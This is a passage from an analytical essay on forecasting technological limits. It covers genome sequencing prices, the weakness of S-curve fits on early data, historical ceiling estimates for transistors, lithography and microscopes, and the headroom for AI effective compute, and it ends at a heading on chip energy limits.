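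Very large projects are appearing too. One customer quoted by Ultima Genomics sequences more than 100,000 genomes a month, and the Precure programme led by the Mayo Clinic plans to collect data from a million samples. Ultima Genomics (2026) also announced a project to sequence DNA from more than 100 million species as training data for AI models of biology. These are a supplier's announcements, and the projects may not all go ahead at full size. Such demand would also keep few machines busy, since a million human genomes would occupy only 17 of Ultima's larger machines for a year.

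Screening every newborn would be a much larger market. With about 130 million births a year, it would require some 2,200 machines and $7.8 billion of reagents annually, almost twice Illumina's total revenue in 2025. It is uncertain whether health services would pay for it. McElwee and colleagues found 130 economic studies of sequencing, but only five covered prenatal, newborn or healthy-population screening. For diagnosis, all six studies that measured value by patients' length and quality of life found at least one use of sequencing worth its cost. In Dutch cancer care, three such studies found that whole-genome sequencing was not worth its cost under their main assumptions, but could be if it became cheaper.

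## What the shape of the past curve can reveal

A popular shortcut for estimating a technology's ceiling is to fit an S-curve to its past record and take the limit from the fitted formula. For prices, that limit is a floor. The method requires only past data, with no analysis of the physics or component costs, but it usually doesn't work early on because of the formula itself.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

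The usual formula is the logistic function,

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

where y is performance at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t0 is the midpoint, when performance reaches half the ceiling. For a falling cost, a forecaster can use the inverse, such as genomes per dollar. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost the same as the exponential K e^(r(t − t0)). Writing x for e^(r(t − t0)), the exponential is Kx and the logistic is Kx/(1 + x). The logistic is therefore lower by a fraction of

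1 − 1/(1 + x) = x/(1 + x) = y/K

The shortfall from a pure exponential equals the share of the ceiling already reached. If the ceiling is ten times today's value, the latest reading is 10 percent below the exponential, and a reading taken one doubling earlier was only about 5 percent below. With 10 percent noise in each reading, the shortfall is barely visible. If the ceiling is a thousand times today's value, the shortfall is 0.1 percent. Averaging readings reduces noise only by the square root of their number, so it would take about 10,000 readings at today's level to bring the noise down to 0.1 percent, and NHGRI's whole series has fewer than a hundred.

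Suppose that a technology starts at 0.1 and doubles every year, and that its ceiling is either 1,000 or 100,000:

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 6 | 6.36 | 6.40 | 0.6% |
| 8 | 25.0 | 25.6 | 2% |
| 10 (today) | 92.9 | 102 | 9% |
| 12 | 291 | 408 | 29% |
| 15 | 766 | 3,170 | 76% |
| 20 | 991 | 51,200 | 98% |

Even the 9 percent gap is larger than what a forecaster could detect, because the forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate and the starting value from the data. If the second curve starts 2 percent higher and grows by 98.6 percent a year instead of 100, the gap in year 10 shrinks to about 4 percent, and the gap in every earlier year is at most about 2 percent. Both curves then fit ten years of noisy data equally well, but ten years later they differ by a factor of about 50.

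Simulations show the same problem. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, generated 16 noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and tried to recover the curve with standard software. The software found no answer when the points stopped at 12 percent of the ceiling, and it also failed when they stopped at the midpoint. With points up to 88 percent of the ceiling, estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and with points up to 95 percent, from 0.90 to 1.18. This was a harsher test than most cost data would be, because Cook's noise was the same size everywhere and swamped the smallest values. But the software was not the only cause of the failure. A commenter applied a Bayesian method, which always gives some answer, to 10,000 points from the early part of the curve. The method recovered the growth rate well, but the ceiling remained highly uncertain.

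### When the curve is not logistic

All of this assumes that the technology follows a logistic curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes S-curves more generally as exponential growth multiplied by a damping term, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In the logistic function, this term is 1 − y/K, which falls linearly as y rises from the start, so even early data contain a faint trace of the ceiling, K. But if growth instead continued undamped up to half the ceiling, even an infinite number of perfect readings from that early period could not distinguish one ceiling from another. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to such data still gets an estimate of the ceiling, but it comes from the choice of formula.

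Early estimates of the ceiling also tend to be too low. Sandberg and colleagues find that these estimates drift towards twice the current level, which puts the curve's midpoint close to the present. They suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that the damping sets in early and then weakens.

A famous population forecast fits this pattern. According to *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022), the biologist Raymond Pearl fitted a logistic curve to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910 and obtained a ceiling of 197 million, 2.1 times the 1910 population of 92 million. The 2020 census counted 331 million people. Pearl had 120 years of good data, and the paper attributes the error to his choice of function, not his parameters.

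### How much of the curve a fit needs

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) is the standard study of these errors. Debecker and Modis ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data, varying the noise and the part of the curve that the data covered, and tabulated the resulting uncertainty in each parameter. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the fit gives the ceiling to within 20 percent at 90 percent confidence.

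The standard formula for fitting errors gives nearly the same result and also covers other parts of the curve. The calculation assumes a true ceiling of 100, twenty evenly spaced readings starting at 1 percent of that ceiling, and noise small enough that 95 percent of the readings fall within 10 percent of the true curve.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Range of ceilings that fit the data (90% confidence) |
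|---|---|
| 10% | 32 to no upper limit |
| 25% | 65 to 220 |
| 50% | 84 to 123 |
| 75% | 92 to 110 |
| 90% | 95 to 106 |

The ranges are approximate, especially in the top rows, but they narrow as performance approaches the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the data are also consistent with growth that never stops. At a quarter, the upper end of the range is more than three times the lower end, which may still be good enough for a forecast in orders of magnitude. Beyond the midpoint, the fit is quite precise.

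To use this precision, a forecaster has to know that the data cover half the curve, which depends on the ceiling that the fit is supposed to find. Fitted ceilings tend to be low, so the data seem to cover more of the curve than they do. Debecker and Modis also drew their data from true logistic curves, as in the calculation above, so their figures include errors caused by noise but not the kind of error that Pearl made.

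### The false floor of 2012 to 2014

Sequencing is a test case for curves that have visibly flattened. NHGRI's cost per genome fell almost a thousandfold in four years, then stayed between $4,008 and $7,666 from January 2012 to October 2014. It was $5,901 in April 2012 and still $5,731 two and a half years later. At the end of 2014, anyone who fitted a curve with a floor to these data would have put the floor between $5,000 and $6,000, and the statistical error would have been small because almost three years of data lay along the flat part.

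The cost per genome was $1,363 in July 2015. It fell to $1,015 in February 2017 and $525 in 2022, once the dates in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* are corrected. The cheapest sequencing an outsider can now buy costs about $100, at most a fiftieth of the supposed floor.

Early data can't explain this, since by any fit the curve was nearly complete. The fit measured what genomes cost with the machines and prices of those years. The drop in 2015 showed that this cost wasn't even the design limit of the existing chemistry.

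### Successive S-curves and their envelope

A plateau can also end when a new design with a higher limit replaces the old one, as happened with airspeed records. Forecasters call the line that touches the tops of the successive S-curves an envelope curve, and in the late 1960s the physicist Robert Ayres promoted forecasting from the envelope instead of from any single design. If a new design arrives every five years with ten times the ceiling of the last, the envelope grows by 58 percent a year, even though each design's own curve flattens out. Someone who fitted an S-curve to the latest design could predict its limit correctly and still underestimate the technology's performance by a factor of ten within five years.

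*The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of hard drives, whose storage per unit area roughly doubled every year for two and a half decades, with five technologies contributing to the trend. The paper describes the same pattern in sequencing, and NHGRI's early figures support this. With Sanger machines, the cost halved about every 1.3 years until July 2004, then only every 2.2 years until October 2007. A cost floor fitted to that slowdown would have been in the millions of dollars, just before massively parallel machines arrived.

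Physical limits also cap the envelope, but estimating that ceiling from the envelope's shape has the same arithmetic problem as before, and real envelopes are much bumpier than a logistic curve. A smooth envelope also doesn't guarantee another design, because forecasters draw these curves in hindsight, for technologies in which a successor did appear.

### Forecasting without a ceiling

Another approach is to extend the trend without a ceiling and measure how wrong such forecasts have been. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this for 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. For each past date, they fitted six formulas, none with a ceiling, to the earlier data and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law, in which cost falls as total production grows, did best. The general form of Moore's law, in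 which cost falls exponentially with time, was close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production also tends to grow exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also finds only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

Nagy and colleagues measured forecast error as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost, and found that the square root of its size rose by about 0.025 for each extra year of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of about a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of about a factor of five. They also found that extra parameters can make forecasts worse. A formula combining Moore's and Wright's laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it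 from the comparison. A fitted ceiling is also an extra parameter, and early data barely constrain it.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Doyne Farmer and François Lafond developed this into a method that gives a probability for each future price. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes every year by a constant trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If the forecaster estimates the trend from m years of changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

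v² (τ + τ²/m)

where v is the typical size of a yearly shock. A small-sample correction makes it somewhat larger. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from having misjudged the trend. With five years of data, the typical error is 3.2v after five years and 10v after twenty. Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 6,391 past forecasts of up to twenty years. The squared errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large, because good years tend to follow good years. Allowing for this made the model fit well.

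If many technologies had been close to their ceilings, trend forecasts should have been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of their series were long enough to test this. They may also have missed some ceilings, because they used the full record to choose their 53 technologies and left out any that had improved too little. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a test on six energy technologies in which both expert and trend-model forecasts were too pessimistic about how fast costs would fall. Overall, ignoring the ceiling has added little error to forecasts over about a decade.

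DNA sequencing was the most erratic of the 53 technologies. Its cost fell by an average of 57 percent a year, but with v = 0.83, a typical shock could more than double or more than halve the cost relative to the trend. The data stopped in 2013, so later figures can test the forecast. Extending the trend from October 2013 to May 2022 gives about $4 per genome in 2013 dollars. The actual cost was about $420 in the same dollars, a hundred times more. The forecast was terrible, but the miss was well within the method's range, because the paper's formula, with the allowance for runs of good years, gives a typical error at that distance of a factor of about 70 in either direction.

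The fitted floor of $5,000 to $6,000 was ten times too high in 2022, which was still closer than the trend forecast. But the trend forecast had a realistic error range, even if it was so wide that few people could have planned around it. The fitted floor implied that prices would never fall below it, and laboratories were paying less within a year.

### The case for logistic fitting

Theodore Modis, who by his own estimate has made more than 15,000 logistic fits to historical data, accepts much of this criticism. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007), he warns that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling. He makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, which usually gives recent points more weight. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18 percent too low ten years later. He reasonably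 replied to critics that this was within the error he would expect at 95 percent confidence.

His main defence is that logistic growth is a natural law. It applies when a "species" that can multiply competes for a limited niche, as rabbits do on an island. In his view, no natural niche stays partly filled. A forecaster should therefore fit a logistic only if they have identified a stable species and a limited resource, or if the data already follow a large part of the curve. *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (2024), which updates an earlier forecast by Modis, adds that the curve should describe physical quantities, because prices need not follow natural growth. By these rules, nobody should have fitted a logistic to the price of a genome, and the false floor doesn't count against the method.

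The rules are sensible, but they make the method hard to test. Shale oil pushed American production off its logistic path, and *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) called it a "mutation" with a logistic of its own. That may describe the change well afterwards, but a forecaster needs to know beforehand whether a mutation is coming, and in technology a new design is a mutation. Modis says a forecast allows for the kinds of events that occurred during the period of the data, such as competitors launching powerful products. This helps with ordinary competition, but not with the first new method in thirty years.

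Modis's own example of Microsoft shows how much these forecasts depend on judgement. He fitted one S-curve to the company's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. In 2007 he favoured the second, which suggested that Microsoft might have filled half its niche. Its revenue would then be near its peak, unless the company changed so much that it became a different species. Its annual revenue has since grown from $51 billion to more than $280 billion. That exception makes the forecast hard to disprove, because one could argue that cloud computing did turn Microsoft into a different species.

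### When a fit helps

A fit is most useful when the data extend well past the midpoint, one stable design has produced all of them, and the ceiling is known from some other source. The last condition matters most, because it removes the parameter that early data can't supply. With K known, the logistic becomes a straight line,

ln(y / (K − y)) = r(t − t0)

and the forecaster has to estimate only the growth rate and the midpoint. What comes out is a date, not a ceiling.

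Outside knowledge of the growth rate is less helpful for estimating the ceiling than it may seem. Sandberg and colleagues simulated five noisy readings from before the midpoint of a curve with a ceiling of 1. Their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it. But they assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, a range that averages 1, so part of the accuracy came from that assumption.

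Silicon solar cells meet all three conditions. Physics sets their efficiency limit at 29.4 percent, the record is already close to it, and the material hasn't changed. The best cell went from 25.6 percent in 2014 to 28.29 percent in 2026, which gives a growth rate r of about 0.11 a year. At that pace, closing half of the remaining gap would take about six years. A rate based on two points is uncertain, and progress may now be faster, given LONGi's three records in 2026, but an error in the rate would change the date by a few years, not the ceiling.

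Genome prices meet none of the conditions. They reflect several designs and the suppliers' margins, and the physical limits are too far below today's price to serve as K. The price record therefore gives no reason to change the estimate of about $45 for a research genome, but it does help estimate how long reaching that price could take. The cost took between five months and almost three years to halve, depending on the period, so the two halvings from $180 to $45 could take from less than a year to more than five.

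## How earlier estimates of ceilings turned out

People have used physics and engineering to estimate the limits of many technologies besides sequencing. Some of these estimates are old enough to check, and their accuracy helps in judging how far to trust a new one.

### The smallest transistor

Engineers have published minimum sizes for transistors since about 1960. Wallmark and Marcus (1961), in *Maximum packing density and minimum size of semiconductor devices*, calculated that a cubic inch could hold at most about 10^10 components. They gave four main reasons: the number of added impurity atoms (doping) that a semiconductor depends on varies randomly and might be far from the intended number in a very small device, cosmic rays can upset or damage devices, densely packed components have to get rid of their heat, and fabrication tools have limited precision. For a computer with 100,000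 components that should run for a month between failures, they concluded that "the end of the road to smaller size has already been reached." Their 1962 paper, *Minimum Size and Maximum Packing Density of Nonredundant Semiconductor Devices*, put the minimum at a cube with sides of about 10 micrometres, within a factor of two to five of the active region of many devices of the time.

Today's transistors are more than a hundred times smaller in each direction. All four problems are real, but the calculation assumed that every component had to work, which is what "nonredundant" means in the title. Wallmark and Marcus suggested redundancy as a remedy, and memory chips now have spare rows and error-correcting codes. The resolution of fabrication tools was also not fixed by nature.

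Hoeneisen and Mead (1972), in *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, made a more careful estimate for the MOS transistor, the type used in nearly all modern chips. Current flows from a source to a drain through a channel, and a gate above the channel switches it on and off through a thin layer of insulating oxide. A zone without mobile charge surrounds the source, and another surrounds the drain. If the channel is so short that the zones meet, the gate can't switch the current off. Heavier doping makes the zones thinner, but the gate then needs a stronger electric field across the oxide, and too strong a field destroys it. The strength of the oxide therefore limits how heavy the doping can be, and so how short the channel can be.

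For a transistor running at 2 volts, this gave a minimum channel length of about 0.4 micrometres, a tenth of the shortest at the time. Hoeneisen and Mead also recalculated the effect of random doping. In the smallest transistor they considered, with a channel of 0.15 micrometres, the critical volume held about 170 impurity atoms. That number typically varies by √170, or about 13, and the transistor could tolerate a deviation of 68. A chip with a million such transistors would therefore probably have none outside the tolerance.

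Manufacturers went below 0.4 micrometres in the 1990s. Hoeneisen and Mead had limited the electric field in the oxide to half the level at which serious trouble begins, a margin they called arbitrary. They had also ruled out oxides thinner than 5 nanometres, because electrons leak through them. In 1998 *MOS Scaling*, by the Intel engineers Thompson, Packan and Bohr, put the minimum at 1.6 nanometres. They accepted as much leakage through the gate as a switched-off transistor already has, about 1 ampere per square centimetre. That is some ten billion times the current Hoeneisen and Mead gave for the strongest field they considered.

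One of the 1972 figures has lasted much better. Hoeneisen and Mead calculated that below about 20 nanometres the two zones would meet even with no voltage applied. Flat transistors in mass production never got far below that length, and from 2011 manufacturers raised the channel into a fin with the gate on three sides. The estimate covered only MOS transistors "as we know them today", so the new shape didn't contradict it.

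Thompson and colleagues themselves predicted in 1998 that conventional transistors would reach their limit in 2002, at a gate length of 0.10 micrometres. By about 2004, Intel was selling chips with gates half as long, which it achieved partly by accepting more leakage. In 2007 it replaced the plain oxide with an insulator that gives the gate the same control through a thicker layer, as their paper had proposed.

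Such misses were common. *Physical Limits of Silicon CMOS* describes more than two decades of papers announcing barriers at 1 micrometre, then 100 nanometres, then 10 nanometres, all of which had proved wrong by the time it was published. Extrapolating the trend in feature size worked better over the same period. *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988) assumed that features would keep shrinking by 13 percent a year and projected a size of 0.1 micrometres for around 2000, which was about right.

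### Printing circuits with light

Some engineers expected the printing of circuits to fail before the transistors did. A paper published by the National Academies warned that the limits of this printing process, called lithography, might keep the theoretical minimum channel length from ever becoming practical. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed where those limits came from. The smallest feature a lens can print is

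resolution = k1 × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens and k1 depends on the optics and the light-sensitive coating. In the late 1970s, experts thought k1 was about 1, NA could hardly exceed 0.167 and the shortest practical wavelength was 240 nanometres. The limit was then 240/0.167, or 1.4 micrometres.

The figure for NA came from chip makers' requirement that the depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp, be three times the resolution. Depth of focus is about 0.5 × wavelength/NA², so a larger lens has a shallower one. Setting 0.5/NA² equal to 3/NA gives an NA of 0.167. Over the following decade, chip makers learned to work with a shallower focus, lens makers built much larger lenses, and better coatings and more skilled users brought k1 down to 0.8 in production and below 0.5 in research.

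At the same wavelength, the physical limit was 60 nanometres, 24 times finer than the estimate of 1.4 micrometres, because NA can't exceed 1 in air and k1 can't go below 0.25 for regular lines printed in a single exposure. By 1994 the experts had lowered their estimate of the limit to 0.2 micrometres and expected a replacement for optical lithography within three or four years. That estimate was also wrong, since chipmakers still used 193-nanometre lasers for the 14-nanometre chip generation.

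The table compares these estimates with what manufacturers later achieved. The last column is based on assumed sizes of about 20 nanometres for channels and gates and about 40 nanometres for printed lines, which are close to the finest lines those lasers can produce in one exposure.

| Estimate | Limit | Distance from the technology of the day | How much smaller manufacturers went |
|---|---|---|---|
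| Wallmark and Marcus, 1962 | 10 micrometres per device | 2 to 5 times | over 100 times |
| Hoeneisen and Mead, 1972 | 0.4 micrometres at 2 volts | 10 times | about 20 times |
| Lithography experts, late 1970s | 1.4 micrometres | 1.8 times | over 30 times |
| Lithography experts, 1994 | 0.2 micrometres | a few times | about 5 times |
| Thompson and colleagues, 1998 | 0.10 micrometres | two chip generations | about 5 times |

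None of the estimates left room for more than a tenfold improvement. Fitted S-curves are similarly biased, since early fits tend towards a ceiling of twice the current level. Experts' estimates are probably biased because they take some of their inputs from current practice. Henderson thinks that long experience with one design made such values seem so natural that engineers mistook them for absolute limits.

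### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Another limit stopped the rise in speed while transistors were still shrinking. Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, according to the magazine Asterisk. Few forecasts had allowed for this. *The end of scaling*, a 1999 University of Washington course slide, projected 5 million transistors per square millimetre and a clock rate of 40 gigahertz once channels reached 30 nanometres. The density was about right, but the clock rate was roughly ten times too high.

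The cause was heat. A circuit that charges and discharges a capacitance C to a voltage V, f times a second, uses power CV²f. In the 1970s Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out what happens when a manufacturer shrinks every dimension and the voltage by the same factor, for example to 0.7 times their previous values. C falls to 0.7 times its previous value, V² falls to 0.49 times, and the clock can run 1/0.7 times as fast, so each circuit uses 0.49 times as much power. Twice as many circuits fit in the same area, so the heat per square centimetre stays the same.

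Transistors could shrink and run faster without producing more heat per square centimetre only while the supply voltage kept falling. A lower supply voltage requires a lower threshold, the voltage at which a transistor switches on. In the transistors Thompson and colleagues measured, lowering the threshold by 85 millivolts or less was enough to make a switched-off transistor leak ten times as much. They gave 0.25 volts as the lowest usable threshold, and that limit has roughly held. With the supply voltage fixed, shrinking every dimension to 0.7 times its previous size and speeding up the clock to match doubles the heat per square centimetre. Iwai (2009) described power consumption as the limiting factor.

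In 1972 Hoeneisen and Mead put the limit on clock speed at 10 to 30 megahertz, about a hundred times too low, but their heat calculation came surprisingly close to the real limit. The 10 megahertz figure assumed that one aluminium wire 0.41 micrometres wide supplied a thousand circuits, and a wider wire would solve that problem. For circuits whose transistors were never on together, they calculated 0.71 watts of heat per square centimetre at 10 megahertz. Heat rises in proportion to clock speed, so such a chip would reach 100 watts per square centimetre, roughly what a fan and heat sink can handle, at 1.4 gigahertz. Clock speeds levelled off at two to three times that.

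According to Asterisk, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, although transistors kept shrinking. Nobody could have predicted this by calculating the smallest possible transistor.

### How microscopes got past Abbe's limit

In 1873 the physicist Ernst Abbe derived the diffraction limit for microscopes, the same limit that chip makers later worked around. Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2014) puts it at about 0.2 micrometres, which is fine enough to show the parts of a cell but not most viruses or single proteins. According to the Max Planck Institute for Multidisciplinary Sciences' *About Stefan Hell's research*, the limit stood for more than a century and is carved on a stone memorial in Jena.

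A lens turns every point of light into a blurred spot, so two nearby points that shine together merge into one. Abbe reasoned correctly about the lens, but the conclusion about microscopes also depended on neighbouring points always shining together. Hell saw that a microscope could put neighbouring molecules into different states, so that only some of them shine at a given moment.

In the method that Hell proposed with a colleague in 1994 and demonstrated in 1999, a laser makes dye molecules glow and a second, ring-shaped beam forces those around the edge of the spot to go dark. Any remaining light must come from the centre. Both beams are as blurred as Abbe's limit requires, but the region that still glows is smaller:

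resolution ≈ wavelength / (2 NA √(1 + I/Is))

Here I is the intensity of the second beam and Is is a constant that depends on the dye. An intensity of 99 times Is makes the resolution ten times finer. The formula sets no limit on how fine the resolution can get, though strong light eventually destroys the dye.

Eric Betzig and William Moerner, who shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hell, contributed to another method, which lights up a few scattered molecules at a time and calculates the centre of each blurred spot. The error is roughly the spot's spread divided by the square root of the number of photons, so a molecule whose spot has a spread of 100 nanometres and contains 10,000 photons can be located to within about 1 nanometre. In his Nobel lecture, Hell (2014) put the resolution of such microscopes in single-digit nanometres.

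Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* (2014) stresses that nobody has broken Abbe's limit, because a lens still can't focus light to a smaller spot than the limit allows. In practice, the limit also still applies to an ordinary microscope looking at a sample without switchable dyes. A forecaster in 1900 who took Abbe's limit as the ceiling would have been permanently right about lenses and right about ordinary microscopes for at least a century, but wrong about what biologists would eventually see with light.

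### Disk drives and limits that fulfil themselves

Companies using the same technology can disagree about where its limit lies. A disk drive writes data with a head, a small electromagnet that moves just above the disk. In the 1970s manufacturers ground these heads from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, and doubted that they could grind them much finer. The alternative was the thin-film head, made with the chip industry's printing methods. The business scholar Clayton Christensen studied the change in 1992 and found that companies had switched at very different recording densities. IBM switched early, while Hitachi and Fujitsu kept improving ferrite heads and reached considerably higher densities before they switched. IBM therefore gave up on ferrite heads before they had reached their physical limit.

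Henderson also cites Christensen's finding that individual companies' forecasts of limits were self-fulfilling. A company that expected a component to stop improving invested in its replacement instead, and the component stopped improving for lack of investment.

The same could have happened in lithography, where IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray machines. Henderson points out that if X-rays had replaced light on schedule, analysts could have used the resolution formula to explain the change afterwards. The estimate of 1.4 micrometres would then have looked correct, even though light could print lines more than thirty times finer.

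### Two forecasts for sequencing

In 2004 four geneticists, three of them at Harvard Medical School, calculated what a sequencing machine would have to do to read a person's genome for $1,000. They assumed that each reading of a base would be 99.7 percent accurate, so three readings would be enough to meet their target of one error in 100,000 bases. To read nearly all of a person's two sets of chromosomes at least three times, a laboratory would have to read about 40 billion bases. A dollar therefore had to buy 40 million bases, 10,000 to 100,000 times as many as it did then. If the new machine cost as much to buy and run as existing ones, it would have to read about 450,000 bases per second instead of 24.

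This was a specification rather than a ceiling, and part of it held up well. NHGRI's cost per raw base fell below the required level in mid-2015. The price of a genome didn't reach about $1,000 until 2017, because NHGRI's standard was 90 billion bases instead of 40 billion.

The calculation was wrong about running costs. Ultima rates its larger machine at 60,000 genomes a year, which is about 180 million bases per second, or 400 times the specified speed. If a machine that fast cost no more per day than those of 2004, a genome of 93 billion bases would cost about $6. The machine itself costs only about $4 per genome, but the reagents cost $60, because a machine that reads more bases also uses more reagents. The 2004 group had treated reading speed as the main obstacle, but now that machines are faster, reagents are the main cost.

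The second forecast went out of date much faster. In November 2009 the group that estimated a speed of 30 bases per second for optical sites described a $100,000 genome as hard to reach, but by NHGRI's figures a genome had cost $70,333 in October. Since the cost was halving every five months and scientific papers take months to publish, the claim may well have been true when the group wrote it.

### Limits that held

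Airliner cruising speed is the clearest case of a ceiling that has held for decades. The Boeing 707 of 1958 cruised at around 900 km/h, and the Boeing 787 cruises at about the same speed today. In the 1960s many people expected supersonic airliners to take over. Boeing put the cockpit of the 747 above the main deck partly so that airlines could load freight through the nose once passengers had moved to faster aircraft.

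Economics and regulation have kept most airliners below the speed of sound, although Concorde carried passengers at twice that speed from 1976 to 2003. Close to the speed of sound, shock waves form around the aircraft and drag rises steeply, which makes faster flight much more expensive. Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio at full speed was about 7, compared with about 17 for a 747. With equally efficient engines, it would have needed about 2.4 times as much fuel to carry the same weight over the same distance. Its engines were more efficient at that speed, but it was a heavy aircraft with only about 100 seats, so it still burned several times as much fuel per passenger. Many countries also banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise.

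Other limits have held because of physics alone, including Carnot's limit for heat engines, Shannon's limit for codes, and the efficiency limit of silicon solar cells. Fuel cells and tandem solar cells are not exceptions, because Carnot's limit never applied to fuel cells and the silicon limit never applied to tandem cells.

The better-known failed estimates are a biased sample. Henderson studied optical lithography because it had lasted unexpectedly long, and the Nobel committee rewarded microscopists for getting past a famous limit. Limits that hold, such as the Carnot limit that engineers work within every day, attract less attention. The opposite bias also exists, since some limits have held only because companies stopped trying to exceed them, and others may still be exceeded.

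A fairer test would follow a set of limits published together before the outcome was known. Intel's 1998 table is a small example. Engineers passed its limits on oxide thickness and gate length within a few years, while its limit on threshold voltage roughly held and helped end the rise in clock speeds. One table is not enough to estimate a success rate, but it fits the wider pattern. Limits are most often wrong when their inputs describe current engineering practice, and the wrong ones are usually too pessimistic.

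### Warning signs

The cases suggest some reasons to distrust an estimate of a ceiling:

1. The ceiling is less than about ten times better than today's best device.
2. An input comes from current practice or a customer's preference, like the lens size in lithography.
3. The calculation covers one design, but the conclusion is about the whole technology.
4. The estimate comes with a suggested way round it, as in 1962 and 1998.
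5. Companies using the same technology put its limit in different places.
6. The forecast follows one quantity, such as speed, and leaves out the heat, fuel or reagents that grow with it.

The first five signs usually mean the estimate is too pessimistic, and the sixth that it is too optimistic. The estimate of about $45 for a research genome shows the first three. It is only four times lower than today's $180, it starts from current prices for kits and computing, and it covers only known methods with modest changes. It counts the costs other than reading, so the sixth sign doesn't apply. The estimate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. For a forecast over several decades, it would be safer to treat $45 as a price that known methods might reach, and to allow for a floor at least ten times lower if a new method appears.

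## How much headroom computing and AI have

Arguments for a singularity rest mostly on computing and AI, where no measure is as simple as the price of a genome. Researchers usually use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better software. If a new training method reaches the same ability with a tenth of the computation, effective compute rises tenfold, as if the developer had bought ten times as many chips. Computation is counted in floating-point operations, each of which adds or multiplies two numbers. Effective compute measures what goes into an AI system, so a trillionfold increase doesn't make the system a trillion times as capable.

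Forethought estimated the headroom on this measure in a March 2025 note, which it calls rough and is less confident in than its other work. It considered three sources of gains and deliberately left out human constraints such as regulation.

| Source of gains | Orders of magnitude left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | How efficiently people learn, plus room to improve on that |
| Chip technology | 2 with present technology, 6 at Landauer's limit | Energy per operation |
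| Chip production | 5 on Earth, 9 more in space | Solar energy available to run the chips |

The three gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add up to 23 on Earth, or 32 with the whole output of the sun.

### Software and the human learner

The estimate of software headroom compares AI training with human learning. Forethought puts a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 operations. Training "GPT-6", at the time only a name for a future model, would take 10^29 operations if the increase in scale from GPT-4 to GPT-6 matched the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of those operations were as useful as one in the brain, people would be learning 100,000 times as efficiently as the model, and software would have room to improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

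Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and better teaching material could help them learn more from it. The brain also evolved through blind search and had to fit in a body. These are good reasons to expect some room to improve on the brain, but the range comes largely from guesses people gave in interviews. Adding it to the first five orders of magnitude gives 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

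The figure of 5 for the first step assumes a model that no one was known to have trained. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Using Grok 4's compute instead reduces the first step to 2.7, and the total becomes 6.7 to 12.7, with a midpoint of 9.7. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so there may have been larger runs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a run of 10^29 operations would come a little over three years after Grok 4, in late 2028.

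Comparing a training run with the brain only works for a system about as capable as a person. Otherwise, a larger run would imply more headroom even though software hadn't become worse. Software is five orders of magnitude behind the brain if matching a person takes 10^29 operations with current methods, or 2.7 if Grok 4 already matches one. Neither figure is clearly right, because language models know far more than any individual but still fail at things people find easy.

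The estimate of the brain's computation is also uncertain. A lifetime total of 10^24 operations corresponds to about 10^15 per second for thirty years. Jacob Cannell's LessWrong post *Brain Efficiency* counts the operations performed by synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has 2 × 10^14 synapses, each active about once every two seconds, so it performs about 10^14 synaptic operations per second. Cannell equates each with one multiplication or a handful of simple operations, which gives 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second. The lower figure would make the software gap ten times larger.

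The 10^24 figure leaves out evolution, which prepared the brain before birth. Whatever evolution prepared has to fit in the genome, whose 6.2 billion bits are far too few to set 2 × 10^14 synapses one by one. So a compact starting design for an efficient learner exists, and a developer who had it could reuse it without repeating the work of finding it. Finding such a design could still take an enormous amount of research.

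### The energy limits of chips

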